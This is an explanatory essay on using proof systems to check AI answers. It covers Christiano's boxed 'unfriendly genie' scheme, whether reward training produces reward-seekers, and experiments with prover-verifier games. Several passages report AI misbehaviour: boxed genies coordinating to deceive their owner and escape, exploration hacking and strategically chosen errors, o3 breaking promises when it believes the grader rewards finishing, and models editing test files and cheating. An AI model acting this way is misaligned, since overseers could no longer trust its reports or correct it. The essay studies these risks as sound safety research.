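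Every useful proof system, even a classical one, relies on some assumption about the prover's goals. The assumption behind completeness is mild, because the prover only has to prefer convincing the verifier to leaving it uncertain. A reward for each successful proof can create that preference if it outweighs what the prover gains from the verifier's uncertainty.

### A genie that wants to be released

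*What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (paulfchristiano, 2010), a LessWrong post by Paul Christiano, proposes a scheme that uses a check to stop false claims and an incentive to prevent silence. The post describes a genie that is far more intelligent than all human scientists and engineers combined and wants to destroy human civilisation. The genie is in a bottle and can communicate only through a filter. The bottle's owner can either destroy the genie or release it into another world, from which it cannot affect ours. The genie cares more about which of these happens than about anything else, including destroying humanity. The owner can also create as many new genies as necessary.

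Suppose the owner wants a proof of some theorem. Even a valid proof might contain a hidden threat or a dangerous program, so the filter doesn't pass the proof on. It checks what the genie wrote and, after exactly ten minutes, reports only whether the genie supplied a valid proof. If so, the owner releases the genie, and otherwise destroys it. Each new genie gets a narrower question, until the answers determine the shortest and alphabetically first proof that the genies could find. Christiano also described a faster version, which adds random constraints until only one proof is left and needs about 80 questions for a proof of length one trillion.

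Fischer's later proposal, the IP-Oracle, uses a similar series of questions but requires a proof even when the answer is no. Christiano thought a genie would probably be unable to prove that it had found the shortest proof, so he relied on the threat of destruction instead. A genie can't falsely claim to have a proof, because it has to give the proof to the filter. It can lie only by withholding a proof it could have given, and then the owner destroys it. If a genie ranks its own release above everything else, no interest in the answer can outweigh that penalty, so the honesty condition seems to hold automatically.

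The commenter Vladimir_Nesov asked why the owner shouldn't just ask the question in plain English if the genie already had a reason to be honest. Christiano answered that the owner can punish only the lies they can recognise. His filter makes one kind of lie impossible, and the owner can deal with the other by punishing every failure to produce a proof, even without knowing whether the genie could have succeeded. As a result, even an honest genie faces destruction if it receives a question with no valid answer.

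In practice, the genie would be an AI that wants people to press a reward button before a punishment button. Christiano believed that such an AI would be much easier to build than one with good values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, replied that this assumed there was already a way to keep an AI's goals stable while it modified itself.

### Would one genie sacrifice itself for the others?

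Yudkowsky also objected that the genies might coordinate without contact. Each genie knows the others are in a similar position and can predict how they will reason. Under *timeless decision theory*, which Yudkowsky had developed, an agent chooses as though its decision also determined the decisions of every agent that reasons the same way. Even if the genies had different goals, they could then settle on an obvious joint plan, as long as it left each of them better off.

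In the comments on *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, jsteinhardt suggested that the genies could all aim for the alphabetically first proof that contains some harmful message to humanity. Any genie that could answer only with a harmless proof would pretend to have found nothing, and the owner would destroy it. The remaining answers would then spell out the harmful proof. Another commenter, nshepperd, imagined that the message would lead people to create a free genie whose goals were a compromise among all the others' goals.

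Christiano and the commenter jimrandomh replied that no genie would join in. A genie that stays silent brings the worst possible fate on itself, and nothing the other genies do later can make up for it. According to jimrandomh, each genie prefers the outcome where all are honest to the one where all join the plot. The situation is therefore not a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would be better off if both cooperated.

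Nesov was not persuaded, arguing that a genie has no separate drive to save itself, only a utility function. If control of our world has any value under that function, he argued, the genies will act together to get it. jimrandomh thought this objection disputed only Christiano's assumption about what the genies want, not his reasoning from it.

jimrandomh did not accept the assumption either. A genie that took over our universe might find an unforeseen way to undo its punishment, and it would then prefer conquest to obedience. Christiano's post had raised a similar worry about the AI with two buttons. The first AI might accept a press of the punishment button if it had helped a future AI escape and trusted the future one to press the reward button many times. He suggested making the AI care only about which button people press first, so that nothing afterwards could change the result.

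Even that would not have settled the matter. In an edit to the post, Christiano compared his argument with the argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put a large prize in a closed box only if it expects you to take that box alone and leave a smaller prize in plain view. The closed box is already either full or empty, so taking both seems better, yet people who take only the closed box end up richer. Christiano thought that a rational AI would not always take both, so he could no longer assume that an AI would always choose the action with the better direct result for itself. For example, it might decline to have its reward button pressed because it suspected that it was in a simulation and that the real button would be pressed only if the simulated AI declined.

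Wei Dai raised another difficulty in April 2012. The genies might commit to cooperating before they look for a proof, when none of them yet knows whether it will win or lose under the plan.

The small formula shows how this could work, although the example is not Wei Dai's. Suppose the owner wants a setting that makes the formula true, and asks for the first one in dictionary order, with 0 before 1. There are three questions, each for a new genie:

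| | Honest genies | First genie withholds its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | Starts with 0? Yes: released | Starts with 0? "No": destroyed |
| Question 2 | Starts with 00? No: destroyed | Starts with 10? Yes: released |
| Question 3 | Is 010 valid? No: destroyed | Is 100 valid? Yes: released |
| Setting found | 011 | 100 |

The lie gets two genies released instead of one, so before the genies know which question each will get, the plan raises every genie's chance of release from one third to two thirds. Each genie can welcome the plan in advance even if it wants only its own release and doesn't care about conquering the world or undoing a punishment. This undercuts the reply that the genies have nothing to offer one another.

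Once the first genie hears its question, though, it knows that honesty will free it and that silence will destroy it. The plan works only if the genie sticks to a deal it would have liked before it knew its position. Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* examines a similar choice. An agent that values only paperclips learns that the millionth digit of pi is odd, and that it therefore controls a universe that could hold $10^{10}$ paperclips or $10^{20}$ staples. Had the digit been even, an agent that values only staples would have controlled a universe that could hold $10^{20}$ paperclips or $10^{10}$ staples. Before they knew the digit, both would have gained on average by agreeing that whichever agent ended up in control would hand it over. Commenters on the post changed their minds more than once about whether the paperclip agent should now give up its universe,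 and did not reach an answer.

The commenter cousin_it doubted that keeping each genie ignorant of the others would be enough for safety. A sufficiently powerful AI might consider a very broad set of possible worlds and work out which were likely to contain an AI like itself. It could then infer much about the people outside from its own program, including that they run many AIs in boxes. Another commenter objected that this argument assumed unlimited memory and computing time, and that it was a poor guide to what a real superintelligence could do.

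Christiano eventually withdrew his claim, adding to the post that "This scheme doesn't work at all" and referring readers to the remarks by Wei Dai and cousin_it. He told Wei Dai that he had not specified the original problem precisely enough for it to make sense.

The filter still rejects invalid proofs when the genies coordinate, so an owner who receives 100 instead of 011 still has a setting that makes the formula true. But the owner loses the assurance that the genies had no influence over which valid answer came out, which the scheme was meant to provide. Fischer's requirement of a proof for every "no" would expose the first genie's lie whatever the genies want, provided they could do the extra work.

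## Does training on a reward produce a prover that maximises it?

As Azar and Micali noted, any process whose answers maximise the average payment can be the prover in a rational proof. A program with no desires would qualify if it calculated the average payment for every possible count and printed the count with the highest.

In reinforcement learning, a network generates answers, a program scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring answers more likely. Training raises the average score over the questions and answers that come up, but it can stop short of the maximum. A rational proof needs the highest-scoring answer to every question, so using Brier's rule to supply the scores would not by itself justify believing the trained network without checking it.

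### What training does with a score

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a paper on training with random rewards, gives the standard formulas. Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a network with parameters $\theta$ gives the answer $y$ to the question $x$. Training tries to increase the average score,

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)],$$

by moving the parameters in the direction

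$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

The term $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction that makes the sampled answer more likely, and the score $r$ sets how far to move in that direction. The network doesn't have to receive the score as input or represent it internally.

The formula "$x_1$ or ($x_2$ and $x_3$)" is true in five of its eight settings. Suppose a network always answers 4 or 5, and its only parameter is the logarithm of the odds that it says 5. If it says 5 with probability $\pi$, its average reward under Brier's rule is $1.5 + \pi/32$, and the gradient is $\pi(1-\pi)/32$. The gradient is positive as long as the network sometimes gives each answer, so training moves it towards the true count. Given enough samples to average out the sampling noise, training finds the answer with the highest average reward in this case.

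A real network uses the same parameters for many questions, and some things it cannot compute. Suppose half of the training formulas are true in a quarter of their variable settings and the other half in three quarters, and the network can't distinguish the two groups. Always reporting one half gives it an average reward of 1.5, the maximum it can achieve, while guessing at random between the two correct shares gives it 1.375. Perfect training would therefore produce a network that gives the wrong count for every formula. Azar and Micali avoid this problem by assuming that the prover has unlimited computing power and so can always compute the answer. They left open whether a verifier could distinguish such a prover from one that can't.

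### Three networks with the same score

Three networks could all learn to count correctly and earn the same reward in training. The first, a *reward-seeker*, works out which answer the verifier will reward and gives it. The second just counts. Training kept its way of counting because it scored well, but nothing in the network represents a score. The third has another goal, such as getting people to adopt a certain piece of code, and counting correctly during training happened to serve that goal.

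Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris compare similar hypotheses in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) and note that each kind of motivation leads to behaviour that reinforcement learning favours. The training score therefore can't show which network the developers have. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that systems that behave almost identically in training can lead to radically different outcomes once deployed.

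A rational proof offers something different for each network.

**The reward-seeker** comes closest to Merlin. Its utility is the payment, so the theorem applies to it if the other assumptions about small losses, computing costs and risk hold. But it responds to the payment it expects, so if the developers stop scoring answers after training and the network notices, the payment no longer gives it a reason to be honest. The theorem also assumes that the prover can influence its payment only through its answer. If the network finds the verifier's random numbers on the same computer, it can report whichever count pays best for the setting that the verifier will test.

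A prover that has learned simply to count, rather than to respond to a score, keeps counting after the scoring stops. For this prover, the theorem shows only that the true count was the right target for training. It doesn't show that training taught the network to give that count.

A network with another goal has no reason to tell the truth once a lie serves that goal better. During training, it might still tell the truth to avoid being changed. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* points out that in most economic models nobody can rewrite a player's utility function in response to the player's moves, but training can do this to an AI, and an AI that knows this may want to prevent it. But that motive does little to deter small lies. Training would barely correct an off-by-one count for a large formula, because the error barely lowers the reward under Brier's rule, yet such a lie can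 flip the answer to a close majority question.

Researchers described networks of this last kind before there was much evidence about them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) traces the worst case, a model that behaves perfectly during training and evaluation but very differently after deployment, to a 2019 paper by Hubinger and co-authors. It also cites a 2022 experiment in which Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent in a video game for collecting a coin. The agent instead learned to run to the right, which earns the same reward as long as the coin is at the right-hand end of the level. This became a standard example of *goal misgeneralization*.

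The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists goal misgeneralization among the terms closely related to *reward hacking*. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking as raising a proxy reward through shortcuts instead of solving the intended task. For a paid prover, it helps to distinguish the two problems. Reward hacking is possible when the stated reward is given for the wrong thing. Brier's rule prevents this, provided that the prover can affect the payment only through its answer. The coin game showed goal misgeneralization: the agent learned something else even though the reward was correct, so a better payment rule would not have helped.

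### From the best-paid answer to a trained network

Debate is a method of training AI systems in which the winning strategy is supposed to be giving correct answers. UK AISI's alignment team says that a developer who has used it would have to show that training taught the systems to play the game well, that the game rewards correctness, that the systems will behave similarly in deployment, and that being right most of the time is safe enough. A developer who trained a network with Brier's rule would have to defend the same four claims, and Azar and Micali's theorem establishes only that the game rewards correctness.

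#### Did training find the best answer?

In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk about the same agenda, Pfau explains why it is hard to prove that training produces a prover that maximises its reward. Training provably reaches the optimum efficiently when the loss is convex, which means roughly that it is shaped like a bowl, so every downhill path leads to the bottom. Today's networks don't have convex losses, so developers need other evidence that training has converged on the strategy the theory describes.

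A flat training curve is weak evidence that a prover maximises its reward, because training can reinforce only the answers that the network produces. In the example with 4 and 5, the gradient is about 250 times smaller if the network outputs 5 once in a thousand answers than if it outputs 5 half of the time. If it never outputs 5, the gradient is zero, so the payments stay at exactly 1.5 and the curve is flat even though there is more to learn.

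A network could fail to say 5 because it can't count or because it is holding back the answer. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* calls it *exploration hacking* when an agent strategically withholds its best answer so that further training won't change its behaviour. This can do harm even if every strategy that earns the maximum reward is safe, because the agent never reaches any of them. In a debate, for instance, a system might know the counterargument that exposes a flaw but not use it, and the judge would then reach the wrong conclusion.

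Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking* that models fine-tuned to hold back in this way could resist later training. They also found that current frontier models can reason about holding back when they know enough about their training.

Exploration hacking requires a system that cares about how training will change it. A plain counter would not engage in it, though it could still get stuck on a poor answer by chance. So before developers can rely on training to produce a counter, they need some assurance that the network doesn't already have another goal.

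#### Will it behave the same way on new questions?

Pfau describes the usual practice as training systems on tasks that people can verify, using them on tasks that people can't, and hoping it works out. Brier's rule has an advantage here because the verifier only tests one setting and doesn't need to know the count. Developers could therefore train a network on formulas far too large for them to work out the count themselves.

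The formulas people care about may still differ from the ones in training. A network may have learned a shortcut that works for randomly generated formulas but fails for formulas describing real software. It may also answer differently when there are signs that nobody is scoring its answers. UK AISI suggests continuing to train the system while it is in use, which would correct some of these errors, but does not expect this to make the system perfectly honest.

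#### Is it enough to be right most of the time?

UK AISI hopes for what it calls asymptotic guarantees, proofs that a training process will meet some specification given enough data, training time and network capacity. It expects that these proofs will usually guarantee a success rate of $1-\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small error rate. Learning theory treats the failures as a random sample of the questions people ask, but UK AISI warns that a sufficiently advanced system might choose which questions to fail on.

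Suppose a network reviews 10,000 changes to a company's software and gives the wrong verdict on ten of them, an error rate of 0.1%. If ten of the changes contain serious security flaws and the errors are random, the chance that the network approves any of the flawed changes is only about 1%. A network that chooses its errors can approve all ten flawed changes with the same error rate.

Training would hardly discourage a network from reporting exactly one half for one formula in a thousand when the true share is 60%, because this lowers its average reward by only 0.00002 per question. A classical proof protects the verifier much better, because its error bound applies to each false claim separately.

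UK AISI suggests, among other things, averaging over many outputs so that nobody acts on a single response. That would reduce the damage from occasional errors, but not from a network that always gives the same wrong answer to a particular question.

### Does the reward become a goal?

In 2022 Alex Turner argued that people were too quick to assume that training produces reward-seekers. His essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, defines a reward optimizer as an agent that would reliably choose reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. Such an agent, if trained to fetch pizza, would choose the reward over the pizza. According to Turner, the reward in policy-gradient training, the method described above, changes a network's computations but need not become its goal. Training would, by his account, mostly produce plain counters or networks with a mixture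 of habits.

*When is reward ever the optimization target* records that the writer gwern disagreed with Turner, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The two views may partly concern different systems. Turner limited his claim to policy gradients without a learned model of the world, whereas a system that predicts the reward of each action and picks the action with the highest prediction is designed to maximise reward.

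Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to test language models for reward-seeking. A reward-seeker should change its behaviour when it comes to believe that the grader, the program that scores it, rewards something else, while a prover that simply counts should not. The researchers trained two copies of a model, each on its own set of thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one set, OpenAI's grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. The documents never showed a model acting on the preferences.

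Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. The researchers tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. The table shows how often the models broke the promise, with about 300 trials in each case.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
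|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. A similar gap appeared in a test that tempted the models to falsify a report. The researchers also gave four versions from the same run conflicting beliefs about harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the models sided more with the grader as training went on. When the conflict was between users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law, the balance between them changed comparatively little.

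This is good evidence that training can make a model more sensitive to beliefs about its grader, and it counts against the view that reward only shapes habits. But it comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The test also can't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that pleases the grader to protect another goal. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking, but only the first fits the theorem about paid provers.

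### What models learn when cheating pays

Training that rewards cheating can teach a model more than a particular trick. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two models on coding tasks and rewarded them whenever their solutions passed the tests. Both learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues examined how far these models shifted their coding style towards a preference that invented documents attributed to the grader. The average shift had risen from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. The documents didn't mention editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something broader about satisfying graders.

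Teaching a model beforehand not to cheat may not prevent this. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, to follow a written constitution that included the rule "Never Game an Evaluation". They then trained both this model and the original, for comparison, on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. Finally, they evaluated both on new programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that a model could pass only by cheating.

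The original model's cheating rate on one set of these tasks rose from 3% to 38%. The models trained on the constitution learned to cheat too, even when the researchers mixed in rewards for following the constitution. The earlier training still had some effect on written tasks unlike the coding exercises, where these models cheated less than the original model did after the same training.

These results suggest that the training signal strongly influences behaviour, which is partly good news for someone who trains a prover on a well-designed reward. Training on a reward for cheating overcame an explicit rule against it, so training on a reward for truth might also overcome some bad habits. But the influence was weaker outside the training tasks. The original model cheated only slightly more on another set of coding tasks and on the written ones.

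Thinking about the grader does not always lead to cheating. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about grading and oversight as capabilities training went on. A critical reply, *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, quotes the post's statement that successful reward hacking remained very rare over the same stretch of training. A model that thinks about how people will grade its work may conclude that it should do the work well.

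AI safety researchers treat reward-seeking as a failure because developers want a model that does what they intended, but a rational proof nearly requires it, since the theorem is about a prover that maximises its payment. A prover like the late version of o3 might therefore be fairly honest under a rule that it believed rewarded honesty. However, o3 still broke its promise 9% of the time when it believed this, and invented documents were enough to change that belief. The documents also described graders with clear preferences, whereas under Brier's rule a true count may pay only minutely more than a false one. None of these experiments tested whether a trained model responds to differences that small.

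## What have trained provers and verifiers achieved in experiments?

Since 2021, researchers have trained neural networks as provers and verifiers, with encouraging results on small tasks. In most of these experiments the verifier is a trained network, so nobody can prove that it rejects every false claim. The researchers can only report how well it did against the provers they trained to fool it.

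*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the basic game. A verifier network is trained to choose the correct answer to a question. A more powerful prover network is trained to send messages that persuade the verifier of a particular answer, whether or not that answer is correct. If the verifier learns to discount anything it cannot check, the prover can persuade it only with checkable evidence. The experiments used small networks and toy problems.

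### Helpful and sneaky provers

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) applied the game to language models, using school mathematics problems with known answers. One large model from the GPT-4 family played both a helpful and a sneaky prover, and the prompt set its role. The helpful prover was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the sneaky prover for incorrect solutions that did. The verifier, a smaller model, was trained to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.

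In each round of training, a fresh verifier learned from solutions that earlier provers had written, and then the prover trained against that verifier. Under the reward that worked best, any solution that the verifier scored below average earned −1. A solution that scored above average earned its score if the prover had done its assigned job, and the negative of that score if it had not.

For comparison, the team trained another prover only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, became slower and less accurate as this training went on. With the helpful prover, the contractors became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and correct much more often, though not as often as those of the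 prover trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*.

The evidence for soundness is weaker. The team tested the verifiers by training new sneaky provers against them with three different rewards. An attack succeeded if the prover's incorrect solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. For the attack that rewarded only a high score, success instead meant that the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. After the first round, verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing power withstood all three attacks for the 8,000 training steps the attacks lasted. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's power remained vulnerable to two of the attacks until the fourth round of retraining.

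Kirchner and colleagues define soundness as resistance to every prover from the same family of models, and acknowledge that they had no simple way to test this. An attack that fails after 8,000 steps might succeed after 80,000. The sneaky prover's errors became subtler over the rounds, and the contractors missed more of them, although this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

The team proved that an equilibrium of their game gives completeness and soundness if the prover always gets a higher reward for doing its assigned job than for failing at it. The reward that worked best in the experiment does not meet this condition. A reward that does meet it made training less stable, perhaps because the two provers drifted into different styles and the verifier learned to recognise the style instead of the errors.

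*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, a follow-up presented in 2026, divides the prover's work between two models to avoid the loss of accuracy. Developers first train a solver purely for correctness, then train a translator to rewrite its solution in a form that a weaker system can check, without changing the answer. Kirchner and colleagues had suggested a similar division. The solver no longer has to write simply, but the verifier is still a learned model.

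### When the game's solution is a proof

Anil and colleagues showed that the equilibria of their game correspond to valid proof systems under certain restrictions on the two players. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that this correspondence fails once those restrictions are relaxed. An equilibrium may then not be a valid proof system, and vice versa.

Their own protocol, the *neural interactive proof*, or NIP, repairs this with a different pair of objectives. For a given prover and verifier, let $\epsilon_c$ be the highest chance that the verifier rejects a true claim, and $\epsilon_s$ the highest chance that it accepts a false one. The two losses are

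$$\mathcal{L}^{v} = \epsilon_c + \epsilon_s, \qquad \mathcal{L}^{p} = \epsilon_c - \epsilon_s.$$

The verifier tries to make both errors small. The prover wants every claim accepted, true or false.

The order of play also matters. The verifier commits to a strategy first, knowing that the prover will then choose its best response (a Stackelberg game). If the claim is that some setting of the variables makes a formula true, the verifier can commit to accepting only if the prover sends a setting that works. The prover's best response is to send one whenever it exists, so the verifier never rejects a true claim or accepts a false one.

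If the prover and verifier chose their strategies at the same time, they could also get stuck with the prover sending gibberish and the verifier ignoring it, because neither would gain by changing alone.

When the verifier goes first, the prover's best response includes the most effective lie available to it. If $\epsilon_s$ is small after that response, no other lie can succeed more often. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that if a problem has any valid proof system, the valid ones are exactly the approximate equilibria of this verifier-first game.

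The same framework describes several other protocols. The last column of the table lists the problems each protocol could solve with ideal players, which are far more than the networks in the experiments could solve.

| Protocol | Provers | Verifiers | Length of exchange | Problems within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues' game | 1 | 1 | One message and a decision | NP |
| Merlin-Arthur classifier | 2, opposed | 1 | One message and a decision | MA: like NP, but the verifier may toss coins |
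| Debate | 2, opposed | 1 | Many turns | PSPACE |
| NIP | 1 | 1 | Many turns | PSPACE |
| NIP with two provers | 2, unable to confer | 1 | Many turns | NEXP: like NP, but with exponentially long certificates |

The last two also have versions in which the verifier learns nothing beyond the answer. These add a second verifier that tries to extract more from the prover. They also add a third that tries to imitate the conversation without the prover's help, because a conversation that can be imitated this way cannot have revealed much.

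The theorem does not provide a method for finding an equilibrium, and training may stop at a strategy that is best only among similar ones. The losses are also defined by the worst case over all possible inputs, but a developer has only a finite set of examples. Hammond and Adam-Day suggest adding a third network that searches for the hardest inputs, and updating the prover faster than the verifier so that the prover stays close to its best response. Even then, "every prover" includes only those that the chosen network could become, and a larger network could produce a lie that the smaller one could not.

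### Graphs and programs

Hammond and Adam-Day (ICLR 2025) tested the protocols on two tasks. The first was to decide whether two graphs, each with about ten points, have the same pattern of connections, ignoring labels. The researchers limited the verifier's network so that it could not reach full accuracy alone.

With the NIP protocol, the verifier learned to classify the solvable cases almost perfectly, while the other protocols in the comparison brought no improvement. This difference reflects the task more than the protocols, because graphs have an easy interactive test in which the verifier picks a random point in one graph and asks the prover for a matching point in the other. The test is impossible in Anil and colleagues' game, where the verifier cannot ask questions, and it is harder to learn with two provers. The clearest benefit was for verifiers that were too weak to solve the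 task alone but could solve it by questioning a trained prover.

In the second task, which was closer to practical use, the verifier had to decide whether a Python program did what a written description asked. For each problem, the researchers took two correct programs and had a model insert a subtle bug into one of them, typically by changing about seven characters. The provers were GPT-4o models, and the verifiers were the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The researchers trained both by *expert iteration*, which means repeatedly fine-tuning a model on its own successful exchanges.

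After eight rounds, both versions of NIP had improved the verifier's accuracy by about 11% over a verifier trained alone. The researchers also ran each test case ten times and counted the cases that the verifier got wrong every time. Most protocols had fewer of these than the lone verifier, and NIP with two provers had the fewest.

But some of that advantage came from a weak baseline. The lone verifier started out rejecting too much, and because expert iteration trained it only on its correct guesses, it learned to accept very rarely. When the researchers replaced some of the guesses with true labels during training, the lone verifier's average accuracy rose sharply, while the effect on the interactive protocols was small and mixed. The change also reduced the number of persistent failures for every protocol, and debate did particularly well.

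Counting persistent failures is a sensible step towards measuring worst-case performance, but it tests the verifier against only one trained prover on a fixed set of programs, so it doesn't limit what a different prover could get past the verifier. Hammond and Adam-Day warn against treating the method in its current form as a guarantee of safety. They also point out that the method at least partly trains a powerful system to mislead a weaker one, and that this skill might work on people.

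### Training only the prover

The alternative is to write the verifier by hand, prove that it is sound, and train only the prover. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, call the result a self-proving model, which gives an answer and then convinces the fixed verifier that the answer is right. They published the work at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 as *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*. "Worst-case" refers to the verifier's soundness, which holds for each question, and "average-case" refers to the model's ability to prove its answers, which is averaged over typical questions.

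Amit and colleagues tested the idea by training a small network, with 6.7 million parameters, to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. Such answers have short proofs. Suppose the network says that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6, and adds the numbers −1 and 3. The verifier checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30, and that

$$84 \times (-1) + 30 \times 3 = 6.$$

Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide the left-hand side, which equals 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. A network that answered 3 would need two whole numbers that make the left-hand side equal 3, but none exist because every such combination of 84 and 30 is a multiple of 6.

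The first training method, *transcript learning*, trains the network, without a reward, to imitate conversations in which the verifier accepted. After this training, the network proved its answer 60.3% of the time, or 96.7% when the transcripts also included intermediate steps of the calculation. A second method, *reinforcement learning from verifier feedback*, rewards the network when the verifier accepts.

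The verifier is sound whatever objective the network learns, so a wrong objective can reduce completeness but not soundness. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiments, a wrong objective could reduce both, because their verifiers could make mistakes that a prover might learn to exploit. When the researchers rewarded a prover only for the verifier's score, it often ended up giving mostly wrong answers that scored well.

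The greatest common divisor is a very easy case, though. Ordinary software has been able to compute it and supply a proof for decades. The experiment shows that a network can learn to produce proofs in the form a fixed verifier requires, but not that it could do so for a question that people care about and can't already answer.

### Deliberation without training

*Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) tested whether existing language models could act as prover and verifier without being trained for those roles. The prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five smaller claims. The verifier, usually a smaller model, accepts, rejects, or challenges the claim that looks weakest, and the prover may revise its answer in reply. An answer counts as trusted only if the verifier accepts it and the prover has never changed it.

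They used 198 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA Diamond benchmark and 513 expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The table compares the trusted answers with the rest.

| Questions | Prover and verifier | Share trusted | Trusted answers correct | Other answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
| GPQA | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% |
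| GPQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite | 57% | 97.3% | 90.7% |
| HLE | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% |
| HLE | GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% |

On GPQA, the first two verifiers' verdicts were informative, but the Gemini verifier's added little because the answers it didn't accept were correct nearly as often as those it did. A much simpler method, asking Sonnet the same question eight times and trusting only unanimous answers, covered 72% of the questions, and 91.5% of those answers were correct. Deliberation took about three model calls instead of eight but was less precise. The two methods make partly different mistakes, and 96.3% of answers were correct on the questions where both indicated confidence.

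On HLE, the Sonnet and Haiku pair's trusted answers were correct less often than the others, though the difference is small enough that chance could explain it. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged the claims it partly understood and accepted those it could not evaluate. Even the strongest pair would be a poor proof system. Its verifier accepted 110 of the prover's 298 false initial answers (37%), according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, a later paper by the same three researchers.

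The later paper also gives different figures for Sonnet and Haiku on GPQA, with 93.5% of trusted answers correct but only 55% of answers trusted. A single percentage would therefore overstate how certain the result for that pair is.

These provers were defending what they took to be the right answer. The later paper also tested a dishonest prover by giving Sonnet the correct answer to each GPQA question and instructing it to argue for a wrong one. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 cases (6.1%). When Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18 wrong answers (9.1%), though the increase could be due to chance. Neither figure is an upper limit for all provers, because Sonnet had no training against Haiku. Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky provers did train against their verifiers and eventually fooled many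 of them.

### What an effective verifier needs

Sedoc and colleagues explain the failures with a condition they call the *effective verifier*. The verifier must be able to confirm valid responses and spot errors before it runs out of patience. Some errors require little knowledge to catch. For example, a verifier can ask how the second step of a chemical derivation follows from the first and notice a bad reply without knowing the answer. But if the prover confidently asserts something false, the verifier has to know enough about the subject to doubt it.

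*Trust but Verify* proposes using the gap between trusted and other answers to warn that a verifier can't judge answers reliably, and says this signal needs no known answers. But the later paper correctly points out that calculating the gap requires knowing which answers are correct. The warning is therefore available for benchmarks but not for new questions, where people would most need it, unless those questions resemble ones with known answers.

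*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* turns the condition into mathematics, with a person as the verifier. Suppose that a false claim passes a properly executed check with probability at most $q$, and that the person executes the check properly with probability at least $c$. Even if every botched check passes, a false claim then passes with probability at most

$$\bar{q} = 1 - c(1-q).$$

The person rejects the claim at the first failed check and accepts it once enough checks have passed to bring the product of these bounds below a chosen limit. The paper proves that this limit holds for every prover, including one that adapts its replies to the conversation. The person accepts a true claim with probability at least the product, over all rounds, of $c$ times the chance that the AI replies adequately in that round.

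More checks therefore protect against false claims but give a true claim more chances to fail. One of the paper's examples is a conference schedule that has to meet 100 requirements, such as no speaker being in two rooms at once. If the schedule breaks only one, checking a requirement at random misses the problem 99% of the time. With $c = 0.9$, $\bar{q}$ is 0.991, and it takes 332 passed checks to bring the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5%. No one would have the patience to do that many, and anyone who did couldn't count on accepting a good schedule, because the guaranteed probability of making no mistake in 332 checks is $0.9^{332}$, less than one in a trillion.

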